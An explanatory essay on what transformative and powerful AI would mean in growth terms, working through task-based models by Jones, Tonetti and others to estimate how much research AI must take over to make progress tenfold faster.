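# What transformative and powerful AI would require: growth rates, task coverage and bottlenecks

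## What do "transformative" and "powerful" AI mean in numbers, and what links them to tasks?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers who quantify this usually use a growth rate, most often an economy growing about ten times as fast as it does today. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the newer term "powerful AI" in a 2024 essay to mean millions of copies of a system that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

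"Transformative" describes an effect on the economy and "powerful" describes a stock of machines, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Neither guarantees the other. A great many artificial geniuses could exist while growth stayed at 3 percent, if something other than a shortage of thinking held the economy back. A fairly standard way to connect the two ideas in economics is to treat an economy, or a laboratory, as a collection of tasks and work out how total output responds when machines become much better at some of them.

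### Definitions by effect

The usual meaning of "transformative" goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of AI a priority. He gave two definitions. The first, which is deliberately rough, is that AI is transformative if it brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

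The second definition is a list, and a system qualifies if it fits any item. One item is AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. Another is AI that could perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than 50 percent of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. The third is surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology built around AI, if it became the main driver of a change of this size. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought a system that fits the list would quite likely satisfy the rough definition too.

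He also wanted a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system with large gaps in its abilities could still be transformative in his sense, for example by speeding up a few important sciences.

Readers tended to take "transformative AI" to mean a much smaller change than intended. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributed this to popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which typically refers to a far milder change. To show the size he had in mind, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

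Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, proposed the growth threshold for transformative AI that many later writers use. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and by about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. She applied the same ratio to the current growth rate of 2 to 3 percent a year, so transformative AI would have to raise growth to 20 or 30 percent. The result depends heavily on using the ratio, since adding the same 0.9 percentage points instead would have put the threshold below 4 percent.

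Cotra's growth rate assumes that people use the software wherever doing so would be profitable. An AI system could therefore count as transformative while growth statistics still looked ordinary because most firms had not yet adopted it.

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the same organisation, examines whether growth of that kind is credible. It defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the world's total output. One reason for doubt is that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year since 1900. In the expert survey that Davidson found most relevant, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average below 5 percent up to 2100, but they were not shown the longer history of growth or asked about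 advanced AI. Over that longer history, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson concluded that another tenfold increase this century is plausible but far from certain.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set a much lower threshold. According to Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it leaves out growth that comes only from having more workers or machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts TFP growth at 1.2 percent a year for American private business since 1950, so the threshold would be 3.6 to 6 percent a year.

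These figures are not directly comparable with Cotra's, because faster TFP growth also increases investment. In standard growth models, output per person eventually grows at the TFP growth rate divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 0.65, the average in Jones and Tonetti's data, the lower bar implies that output per person grows by roughly 5.5 to 9 percent a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than half of Cotra's lower figure.

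Doubling times make the gaps easier to feel.

| Yardstick | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person in the most advanced economies since 1900 | 2% | 35 years |
| TFP growing 3 times as fast as usual | about 5.5% | 13 years |
| TFP growing 5 times as fast as usual | about 9% | 8 years |
| Ten times a 2 percent rate | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Ten times a 3 percent rate, also Davidson's threshold | 30% | 2.6 years |

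An economy that grows 2 percent a year is 22 percent larger after ten years. At 20 percent a year it is six times as large, and at 30 percent almost fourteen times. Both higher rates are tenfold increases, one over growth in income per person and the other over growth in total output, so the choice of baseline changes the ten-year result by a factor of more than two.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, keeps the factor of ten but applies it to any outcome, such as productivity, the survival of heart patients or the efficiency of solar cells. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, is not the Charles "Chad" Jones who wrote with Tonetti. He calls AI transformative for an outcome if it makes progress on it ten times as fast, so AI could be transformative for mathematics but not for drug development. He suggests a second label, "economically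 meaningful AI", for smaller accelerations of perhaps 1.2 or 1.5 times. A rise in TFP growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent would be far less than tenfold, but after 150 years it would make people about 50 times as well off as they are now. Whether growth rates are a good measure at all is a separate dispute.

### Definitions by input

Amodei's definition specifies how many AI systems there are, how capable each one is and how fast it works, but not a growth rate. Two million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 20 to 200 million exceptionally able people.

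Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" describes what AI could do, but it is easily mistaken for a description of AI's economic effects. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek offered it as one description of transformative AI when they opened a conference of economists at Stanford in September 2025, as they recount in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. They asked participants to assume that transformative AI exists and to work out what follows. That was sensible for a conference, but using the description as a definition assumes an answer to a question that Benjamin Jones, whose paper is in the same volume, wanted to leave open, which is whether such geniuses would make progress ten times faster. Amodei himself wrote of "marginal returns to intelligence" and of the other factors that would limit them.

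A third kind of definition counts tasks, and falls between definitions based on the machines and those based on the growth rate. Karnofsky's condition about 50 percent of world wages is one example. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed another, AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that the list of human tasks changes over time. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of the work people did for a living in 1800, and people then found other things to do. A count of tasks therefore needs a date, and Karnofsky gave one by specifying the tasks that "currently" account for wages, as of 2016.

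Counting tasks still has a great advantage, because it is easier to answer whether a machine can do a particular task, and at what cost, than to answer the same question about "the economy". The remaining step is to work out what the results for individual tasks imply for the economy as a whole.

### Output as a combination of tasks

Suppose that producing anything takes many tasks, and that the amounts of all of them together determine output. If Y₁ is the amount of the first task, Y₂ the amount of the second and so on, economists commonly combine them like this:

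Y = [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

The α's are weights for how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks. The scarce tasks are then bottlenecks, or "weak links" in Jones and Tonetti's phrase.

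The formula averages the levels of different tasks, and σ determines which kind of average it takes. If two equally important tasks are both at a level of 1, output is also 1. Suppose machines then raise the first task to 100. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and output is the arithmetic mean, which rises to 50.5. If σ is 1, output is the geometric mean, the square root of the two levels multiplied together, which rises to 10. If σ is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean, which rises only to 1.98. If σ is 0, the weakest task alone determines output, so it stays at 1. As the first task rises from 100 towards infinity, the arithmetic and geometric means grow without limit, while the harmonic mean approaches 2.

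The harmonic mean, which may be the least familiar of these, gives the average speed of a trip whose two halves are equal in distance but travelled at different speeds. A person who walks half of a route at 5 kilometres an hour and covers the other half instantly averages 10 kilometres an hour. No vehicle for the other half can raise that average, because the walk already takes up all of the time. Amdahl's law in computer science uses the same arithmetic to give the speed-up of a whole program when only part of it runs faster.

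Benjamin Jones writes the same formula using θ = (σ−1)/σ instead of σ. His main case, θ = −1, corresponds to σ = 0.5 and gives the harmonic mean. His milder case, θ = −1/2, corresponds to σ = 2/3. The geometric mean corresponds to θ = 0, or σ = 1. The actual value of σ is a contested empirical question.

In the formula, the effect of AI depends on four quantities: σ, task coverage, the use share and the gain per task. Task coverage is the share of tasks that AI can do, weighted by spending on each task. The use share is the fraction of instances of those tasks that people actually do with AI, since a system may be able to draft contracts even though most law offices don't use it. The gain per task is the fall in a task's cost when AI does it or helps with it.

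For small changes, these multiply together. If AI can do tasks that make up 30 percent of all spending, people use it in half of the cases, and it cuts the cost by 20 percent where they do, total costs fall by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 percent, and the same resources produce about 3 percent more. This result does not depend on σ. Benjamin Jones proves the corresponding result for research, where a 1 percent improvement in machines raises the rate of progress by 1 percent times the machines' share of spending, however strong the bottlenecks are.

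Bottlenecks matter when the improvement is large, because a task's share of spending changes as its price falls. At σ = 0.5, halving the price of a task leads people to use about 41 percent more of it, so spending on it falls by almost 30 percent relative to everything else. Each further halving acts on a smaller share and achieves less, until there is almost nothing left to gain. Chad Jones (2026) uses the computer chip as an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk he gave in May. The phone in his pocket has about 100 million times as many transistors as the chips of the early 1970s. Jones adds in the paper of the same title that nobody has become 100 million times more productive, since people still have to decide which calculation is worth doing.

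For large changes, two numbers describe AI more conveniently. The machine productivity multiple, λ, is how many times more productive per dollar machines become, on average, at the tasks they perform. The remaining human share, h, is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards (Benjamin Jones calls it ρ). With λ = 10 and h = 0.2, machines are ten times as productive per dollar and people still do a fifth of their present tasks. "Powerful AI" in effect means a very high λ, without specifying h.

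Many of these models leave out the use share because they assume that a machine takes over a task as soon as it is cheaper. Cotra's condition about profitable use has the same effect. This assumption is reasonable over decades but poor over a few years.

Karnofsky's wage condition requires AI that does half of the world's paid work at about the cost of human workers. In the task model, that means very large coverage with a gain per task close to zero. Jones and Tonetti show that when firms switch a task to machines at exactly the point where worker and machine cost the same, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, because machines then improve at the task faster than people would have. Karnofsky's argument does not rest on the switch alone, since he expected an AI with such broad abilities to be far better than people at some of the work.

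Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. The exact figure is unreliable because they call the paper preliminary and used ChatGPT to date when each task passed to machines. If tasks passed to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

### Infinite software

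Chad Jones illustrates the mechanism by supposing that software became infinitely abundant tomorrow. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so he concludes that people would be just 2 percent richer.

The derivation is short. Jones and Tonetti divide all tasks into those that become infinitely productive, which take a share s of spending, and the rest, which take 1−s. With σ below 1 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so as the amount of software goes to infinity its term in the formula goes to zero. It stops being a constraint, and only the other tasks are left in the sum. Their initial share of spending reveals how tightly they were already holding output back. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

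(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With s = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, and 1/0.98 is about 1.02, which gives the 2 percent gain. The rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by the task's share of GDP holds only at σ = 0.5, and only for small shares. Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 as their baseline in January 2026, as much of the task literature does, but by March they had moved to 0.3. At 0.3, infinite software raises GDP by 0.9 percent.

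"If nothing else changes" is a strong condition. It means that the programmers, offices and computers that used to produce software do not go on to produce anything else. Suppose instead that they move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the inputs already in place. The remaining tasks then have 1/(1−s) times as many inputs as before, output gains that factor on top, and the total becomes

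(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

This matches the formula Benjamin Jones derives for a laboratory that can spend a fixed budget however it likes. At σ = 0.5, infinite software is worth 4 percent, twice as much as before.

The difference between 2 and 4 percent hardly matters for software, but it matters a great deal for large shares, for example when calculating what share of spending would have to become free for output to rise tenfold.

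| σ | θ | Infinite software, inputs stay put | Infinite software, inputs move | Share needed for tenfold output, inputs stay put | Share needed for tenfold output, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | +0.9% | +2.9% | 99.5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | −1 | +2.0% | +4.1% | 90% | 68% |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | +4.1% | +6.2% | 68% | 54% |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | +6.2% | +8.4% | 54% | 44% |

With strong bottlenecks, most of the gain comes from moving people and equipment to tasks where they are still scarce. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold rise in output requires practically all tasks to become free if these inputs cannot move, but only four fifths of tasks if they can.

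Jones and Tonetti also apply the first formula to all cognitive work, defined as anything a remote worker could do at a computer. They assume that this work earns half of all wages, or a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in all of it raises GDP by about 19 percent (they report 18). If the displaced workers move to other jobs, the same calculation gives 78 percent. Neither figure is quite believable, because the lower one assumes that the displaced workers produce nothing, and the higher one assumes that accountants can become nurses and electricians without any loss of productivity. The true gain should lie between the two, and closer to the higher figure the more time people have to retrain.

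The example is also narrower than it sounds, because the 2 percent measures current payments for software. The calculation therefore covers more and better software for the jobs that software already does. It leaves out software that takes over tasks from people, which would raise coverage, and software that speeds up research. People who expect a great deal from AI have these two effects in mind, and Jones and Tonetti add both in their full model.

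### A higher level or faster growth

Everything in the table is a change in the level of output. Infinite software would make the economy 2 percent larger once, about as much as it grows in an ordinary year, and growth would then continue at the old rate. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense is a change in the growth rate, so a tenfold increase in output is a different target from a tenfold increase in the growth rate.

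A one-off gain in output raises annual growth more if it arrives faster. In the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. A gain of that size adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth if it arrives over four years, and about 1.4 points if it takes twenty. A one-off tenfold rise in output over ten years would mean growth of 26 percent a year. Growth would pass Cotra's test during that decade and then fall back.

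In an economy with bottlenecks, growth cannot stay high if only the same tasks keep improving. Jones and Tonetti consider what would have happened if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did. They estimate that private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. This estimate has the same weakness as their other historical figures, and it falls to 57 percent at σ = 0.1. But the direction is what we would expect from the harmonic mean, since the gains from improving a fixed set of tasks run out.

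A one-off improvement normally brings only a one-off gain, but research is an exception because it produces new knowledge, which raises productivity by some amount each year. Benjamin Jones therefore applies the task formula to research tasks and uses it to calculate the rate of progress. If AI doubles what a research budget achieves, productivity grows twice as fast, whereas the same doubling in a factory would only double the factory's output.

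Even this acceleration can fade, because in many fields each further percentage point of progress takes more research than the last. Benjamin Jones cites evidence that this holds for both the economy as a whole and the density of computer chips. If AI made research ten times as effective overnight, productivity growth would jump from, say, 2 to 20 percent. But if the research needed for each further percentage point rose in proportion to productivity, growth would fall to 10 percent by the time productivity had doubled, unless research effort kept growing too.

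Davidson's case for explosive growth centres on a feedback loop. For most of history, he argues, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since. AI that substitutes well for people in production and research could close the loop again, because extra output can pay for more AI systems. The task formula can give a number for how well AI has to substitute for researchers before progress speeds up tenfold.

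## How much research must AI take over to make progress ten times faster?

Benjamin Jones built his model to answer this question for any field of research. With fairly strong bottlenecks (σ = 0.5), he finds that tenfold progress is impossible until AI takes over about half of the tasks that human researchers do today, however well it does them. If machines become only ten times as productive as they are now, AI has to take over about 80 percent of them. The model is small enough to work through by hand, which is worth doing because some of its simplifications make tenfold progress look closer than it probably is.

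Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reduced the model to three questions about a field: what share of the research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how far progress on the whole problem depends on every task going well. The answers correspond to the remaining human share h, the machine productivity multiple λ and the elasticity between tasks σ.

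### A laboratory with a fixed budget

The model applies the task formula to all the research behind some outcome, such as the survival of cancer patients. People can do every task, and for simplicity Jones assumes they are equally productive at all of them. Machines can do a fraction γ of the tasks. He counts all research equipment as machines, including microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI.

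A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more of it per dollar than a researcher would. Suppose a researcher can analyse a batch of images for $100. The laboratory won't use a machine that does the same work for $120, but it will use one that does it for $25. The cheaper machine has a cost advantage of 4.

The laboratory then divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. Cheap tasks get less money than expensive ones, because a little money buys plenty of them. At σ = 0.5, spending on a task is proportional to the square root of its unit cost. A task that costs a quarter as much as another therefore gets half as much money, which still buys twice as many units.

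Once the laboratory has found the best split, research as a whole has a single unit cost. If a unit of a human task costs c_H and a unit of a machine task costs c_M on average, the cost of a unit of research is

[γ·c_M^(1−σ) + (1−γ)·c_H^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

The rate of progress is proportional to the budget divided by this cost. To make progress ten times faster on the same budget, the cost must therefore fall to a tenth of its current level.

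The model also needs starting values for research today. Jones sets the machine share of spending, s, at 1/3, because American and OECD statistics put labour's share of research spending at around two thirds. He sets γ at 1/2 but has no data for this value. At σ = 0.5, these values imply that machines already have a cost advantage of 4. Each machine task then gets half as much money as each human task, so the half of tasks done by machines takes a third of the budget. If a unit of a human task costs $1 and a unit of a machine task costs 25 cents, a unit of research costs about 56 cents.

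### Better machines at the tasks they already do

Suppose that machines improve but take over no new research tasks. If they become twice as productive per dollar, progress is 1.23 times as fast. If they become ten times as productive, it is 1.7 times as fast, and at a hundred times, about twice as fast. Even infinitely productive machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast.

The 2.25 is the product of two factors of 1.5. Once the machine tasks are free and unlimited, they no longer slow the laboratory down, so the same staff make progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also use the third of its budget that it used to spend on machines to hire 50% more researchers, which multiplies progress by another 1.5.

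Even 2.25 is too high a ceiling for AI, since a language model does not speed up physical equipment such as a centrifuge. Jones therefore also considers a case in which AI does only half of the machine tasks and the rest of the equipment stays as it is. Infinitely productive AI then makes progress 1.44 times as fast. In this case λ is only 4, because it is an average that gives heavy weight to the least productive machines.

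AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, is about as close as biology has come to an infinitely productive machine for one task. In his talk, Jones called it a huge achievement but did not expect it to make cancer drug discovery ten times faster. Drug designers still have to run experiments after they know a protein's shape.

### Today's machines at every task

In the opposite case, machines stay as good as they are now but do all the work. The tasks that people did at $1 a unit now cost 25 cents, so the cost of research falls from 56 cents to 25 and progress again becomes 2.25 times as fast. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence of the starting values. If machines take over only half of the human tasks, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

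These results assume that machines would have the same fourfold cost advantage at the new tasks as at the old ones. That probably overstates the advantage, since laboratories have presumably automated the work that suits machines best. If machines only matched the cost of researchers at the new tasks, automating them would not speed up progress. For the same reason, firms in Jones and Tonetti's model gain nothing at the moment they switch to machines.

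### Both at once

Neither kind of advance gets anywhere near ten on its own. For the two combined, Jones derives a general formula:

multiple = [λ^(σ−1) · s · (1−h(1−γ))/γ + h(1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The two terms in the bracket are the machine and human parts of the cost of research, relative to today. The human part starts at 1−s and shrinks in proportion to h, the share of their present tasks that people keep. The machine part starts at s. It grows because machines do a fraction 1−h(1−γ) of all tasks instead of today's γ, and it shrinks because they do tasks more cheaply, by the factor λ^(σ−1). If nothing changes, h and λ are both 1, so the terms add up to 1 and the multiple is 1.

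With Jones's starting values and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

multiple = [3 / ((2−h)/√λ + 2h)]²

When λ = 10 and h = 0.2, machines are ten times as productive and AI has taken over 80 percent of the human tasks. The machine part is 1.8 divided by 3.16, or 0.57, and the human part is 0.4. Three divided by their sum is about 3.1, and the square of that is 9.6. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

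| Human tasks that AI takes over | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

If AI takes over half of the human tasks, even infinitely productive machines make progress only 9 times as fast. With such machines, tenfold progress requires AI to take over 53 percent of the tasks. That share rises to 61 percent if λ is 100 and to 81 percent if λ is 10. If λ is below about 4.4, progress is less than ten times as fast even when AI takes over all the human tasks.

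Jones concludes that how widely AI can take over research tasks matters much more than how brilliant it is at a few of them. The table supports him if machines are already very good. But each kind of progress adds little without a good deal of the other. At today's quality, going from no takeover to a full one yields only a factor of 2.25, exactly the same as infinite quality yields without any takeover.

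λ = 10 is also more demanding than it sounds. Machines start with a fourfold cost advantage, so at λ = 10 they do forty times as much per dollar as a researcher, on average over all of their tasks, including the ones they have only just taken over. At λ = 100 they do four hundred times as much. And since the average leans towards the laggards, AI can't reach these figures by being spectacular at coding and barely competitive at designing experiments.

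### Other bottlenecks and other targets

The threshold of about one half depends on σ = 0.5 and a tenfold target. If λ is unlimited, only the human part of the formula remains, so it is easy to calculate the smallest share of research AI could take over and still reach the target for other values of σ and the target.

| σ | 3 times as fast | 5 times | 10 times | 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | none | 12% | 30% | 39% |
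| 0.5 | 13% | 33% | 53% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 55% | 73% | 80% |
| near 0 | 50% | 70% | 85% | 90% |

At σ = 2/3, the milder case that Jones considers, bottlenecks are weak enough that infinitely good machines could triple the rate of progress without taking over any human work. As σ approaches 0, the rate of progress depends only on the scarcest task. At σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti now prefer for the economy as a whole, AI would have to take over 70 percent of human research tasks to make progress ten times faster.

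The tenfold target is partly a convention. Jones writes that the Industrial Revolution made growth 10 to 20 times as fast as it was before 1700, and he chose 10, which the volume's editors had also suggested. Choosing 20 would raise the threshold at σ = 0.5 from 53 to 66 percent. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 instead would raise it slightly more. People who disagree about whether AI could transform research may therefore be disagreeing about σ, which is hard to measure, even when they seem to be arguing about how capable AI will become.

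σ matters less if machines are very good but not close to perfect. At λ = 10, AI must take over 70 percent of the human work to make progress ten times faster if σ = 2/3, rising to 95 percent as σ approaches 0. With unlimited λ, the range is 30 to 85 percent. AI can therefore transform a field by taking over less than a third of the human work only if bottlenecks are weak and machines are close to perfect.

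### Equipment that AI does not improve

The value of γ is a guess, but it doesn't affect the thresholds when λ is unlimited, because machine tasks then cost nothing, however many there are. At λ = 10 it has a large effect. Under the adoption rule, γ cannot be lower than s, because machines worth using never take up a larger share of the budget than of the tasks. If γ were 1/3, the lowest value allowed, machines today would be no cheaper than people on average, and AI would have to take over every human task to make progress ten times faster. If γ were 0.7, taking over 73 percent of human tasks would be enough.

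The evidence for the machine share of spending is better, but much of the third of spending that does not go to researchers pays for buildings and materials, which AI cannot obviously replace. The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025), who published a comment on the paper, examined these spending shares and their implications for the results, according to Jones. If AI and similar machines account for a smaller part of the budget, less of the research process becomes free when they improve.

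Jones acknowledges that other equipment puts very high values of λ further out of reach, but he states his thresholds for λ as a whole. Accounting for that equipment separately raises them considerably. Suppose, as in his 1.44 case, that AI does half of the present machine tasks and that the other half, done by equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, neither improves nor gets cheaper. The laboratory still pays today's prices for that half, and cheaper work elsewhere can only partly replace it. Even with infinitely good AI, tenfold progress at σ = 0.5 then requires AI to take over 78 percent of human tasks instead of 53.

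Stronger bottlenecks raise the requirement sharply, to 95 percent at σ = 0.3, and as σ approaches 0 tenfold progress becomes impossible. The laboratory would need ten times as much work from equipment that already takes up a sixth of its budget. Even if it spent the whole budget on equipment, progress could be at most six times as fast. AI might help invent cheaper microscopes, but people would have to design, build and install them before any laboratory benefited. In pure mathematics, which needs hardly any equipment, the original threshold of 53 percent is probably more appropriate.

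### Who does the remaining work

The model assumes a fixed budget and fixed prices, which make it easy to solve. Jones defends these assumptions by pointing out that research and development is only about 3 percent of the economy. If the sector is that small, a laboratory can spend more on researchers without driving up wages much. This seems reasonable for one laboratory or field, but less convincing if AI speeds up every field at once and laboratories in all of them want to hire.

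The result depends heavily on the extra hiring. When λ is unlimited, the laboratory spends its whole budget on people and nothing on machines, so it employs 1.5 times as many researchers as before. They all work on the tasks that AI has not taken over. At the 53 percent threshold, each remaining task gets more than three times as much human effort as today.

Suppose instead that there are no extra researchers to hire, and that the money saved on machines only raises existing researchers' salaries. If these researchers can move from the tasks that AI takes over to the tasks that remain, AI must take over 61 percent of the human tasks to make progress ten times faster. If they can't move, and those whose tasks disappear contribute nothing further, AI must take over 85 percent.

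| What researchers can do (σ = 0.5, λ unlimited) | Takeover needed for tenfold progress |
|---|---|
| Laboratories hire more at the same wage, and everyone can do any task | 53% |
| The number of researchers is fixed, but they can switch tasks | 61% |
| The number is fixed and nobody switches | 85% |

Some of Jones's own evidence suggests that switching is hard. In his talk he described a study of scientific papers and patents he wrote with Ryan Hill and others. It found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less likely their new work was to have a large impact, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. Jones traces it to what he calls the burden of knowledge. As the stock of knowledge grows, each person can master only a shrinking share of it.

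The study measures moves between subjects, which may be harder than switching from programming to running experiments in the same laboratory. AI could also supply some of the expertise that a researcher lacks, which is why Jones expects it to make research teams smaller. The last row of the table is therefore too pessimistic as a long-run estimate, but the first row assumes unusually flexible people.

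Progress in the model is proportional to spending, so a larger research budget would reduce the share of research that AI must take over. If AI made each research dollar five times as productive and society doubled its research budget, progress would be ten times as fast. With λ unlimited, it would then be enough for AI to take over 33 percent of research. Doubling the budget might be good policy even without AI, since Jones puts the social return on research at five dollars or more for each dollar spent. But in the 33 percent case, laboratories would need three times as many researchers as they have today, and it isn't clear where they would find them.

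### New tasks for people

The formula assumes a fixed list of research tasks and depends on how many of them people still do, but new tools can add to that list. Jones credits this point to Hall, who gives the example of particle physics. Computers have enormously improved some of the central tasks in that field, yet people still do a large share of the important work.

AI is likely to create at least one new kind of task, which is checking its work. Getting 98 percent of the questions right earns an excellent mark in a mathematics exam, but as Jones pointed out in his talk, a rocket may not fly at all if 2 percent of the system fails. Someone has to find the errors, and if people do this, AI has taken over less of the research than you would expect from a list of what it can do.

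The possible speedup is quite sensitive to how much human work is needed to check AI's output. If AI takes over 60 percent of human research tasks and λ is unlimited, progress can be up to 14 times as fast. If checking then adds back human work equal to a tenth of the original total, people in effect keep half of their work rather than 40 percent, and the limit drops to 9 times. Jones notes that an AI that could reliably verify its own work would avoid much of this extra work. Better reliability could therefore matter more for tenfold progress than better performance on the hardest problems, at least in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

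All of the multiples describe the first moment after AI improves, before new discoveries have changed the field. The acceleration fades if ideas get harder to find, and bottlenecks between industries could also limit it across the economy as a whole. A laboratory that reaches the threshold has therefore met a necessary but not sufficient condition for a lasting tenfold acceleration in growth.

### Accelerations short of tenfold

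Jones also sets a lower bar, "economically meaningful AI", at progress perhaps 1.2 or 1.5 times as fast. At σ = 0.5, progress would be 1.2 times as fast if machines became 1.8 times as productive at their present tasks, even if AI took over no human tasks. It could be 1.5 times as fast if AI took over a fifth of human tasks and machines became twice as productive. Both changes are much smaller than a λ of 10 and a takeover of four fifths of human tasks.

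Speedups well below tenfold still add up to a great deal over time. If infinitely good AI improves only half of the machine tasks, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast. That would raise productivity growth from 1.8 percent a year to the 2.6 percent in Jones's example, and after 150 years people would be about three times as well off as they would have been at the old rate.

The lower target also depends much less on σ. Even as σ approaches 0, where bottlenecks are strongest, the same improvement in half of the machine tasks makes progress 1.2 times as fast. That would count as economically meaningful on Jones's lower figure, without AI taking over any task that researchers do now.

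## Would millions of genius-level systems be enough?

Millions of genius-level systems would probably not be enough if much of the work has to happen away from a computer. Jones found that, at σ = 0.5, no number of geniuses would make progress ten times as fast unless AI could take over about half of human research tasks. Amodei still expects progress in biology to be roughly ten times as fast, even though biology involves a lot of laboratory work. Jones and Amodei disagree less than this suggests, because Amodei also lists reasons why intelligence alone would not be enough. Much of the difference between them depends on how much of a biologist's job AI can do or direct someone else to do.

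### Turning the description into λ and coverage

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei bases the number of copies on the chips used to train the model. After training, the same chips can run millions of copies, which he thought matched projected cluster sizes for about 2027. The speed, 10 to 100 times human, was roughly that of AI systems in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds, 60 times as fast as someone who needs 20 minutes. But this speed is for handling text, so a project that involves waiting for people or slow software won't go 60 times as fast.

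Each of these systems could work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could do anything a remote worker can, such as order materials or tell a technician which experiment to run. It could also operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

The description omits the price of running the systems, which Jones's model requires. If each one were very expensive to run, λ could be quite low even with a million of them. More copies per dollar, greater speed and greater skill all raise λ, but they don't necessarily raise coverage, which depends on what the systems can act on. Skill can also raise coverage, since a laboratory won't give a machine a task until the machine is competent at it. After that, extra skill only raises λ.

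Suppose the world has ten million researchers, which is roughly the actual number, and that ten million copies are running, each costing as much per year as a researcher. At 10 to 100 times human speed, the copies do as much thinking as 100 million to a billion people. That is 10 to 100 times as much as today's researchers do, both in total and per dollar.

In Jones's example, today's machines already have a fourfold cost advantage over researchers, so dividing by four gives a λ of 2.5 to 25. The threshold formula then gives the coverage needed for tenfold progress at σ = 0.5.

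| Work per dollar, compared with a researcher | λ | Human tasks AI must take over for tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | Out of reach: 5.6 times as fast with all of them |
| 100 times | 25 | 70% |
| 1,000 times | 250 | 58% |
| 10,000 times | 2,500 | 54% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 53% |

The rows above 100 allow for greater skill and falling prices. If each copy were worth ten ordinary researchers and ran at 100 times human speed, it would do 1,000 times as much work per dollar. At the slow end of Amodei's range, ten million copies that each cost a researcher's salary would not be enough, even if they could do all of the human work. At the fast end, they would be enough if they could take over 70 percent of it. Making them better or cheaper beyond that point adds surprisingly little. If AI can take over only half of the human tasks, going from 100 to 10,000 times as much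 work per dollar raises the speed of progress from 5.3 to 8.5 times today's.

There could easily be more than ten million copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours, which is equivalent to 500 million people at normal speed. This is a thought experiment about national security, not an estimate of how many copies the available chips could run.

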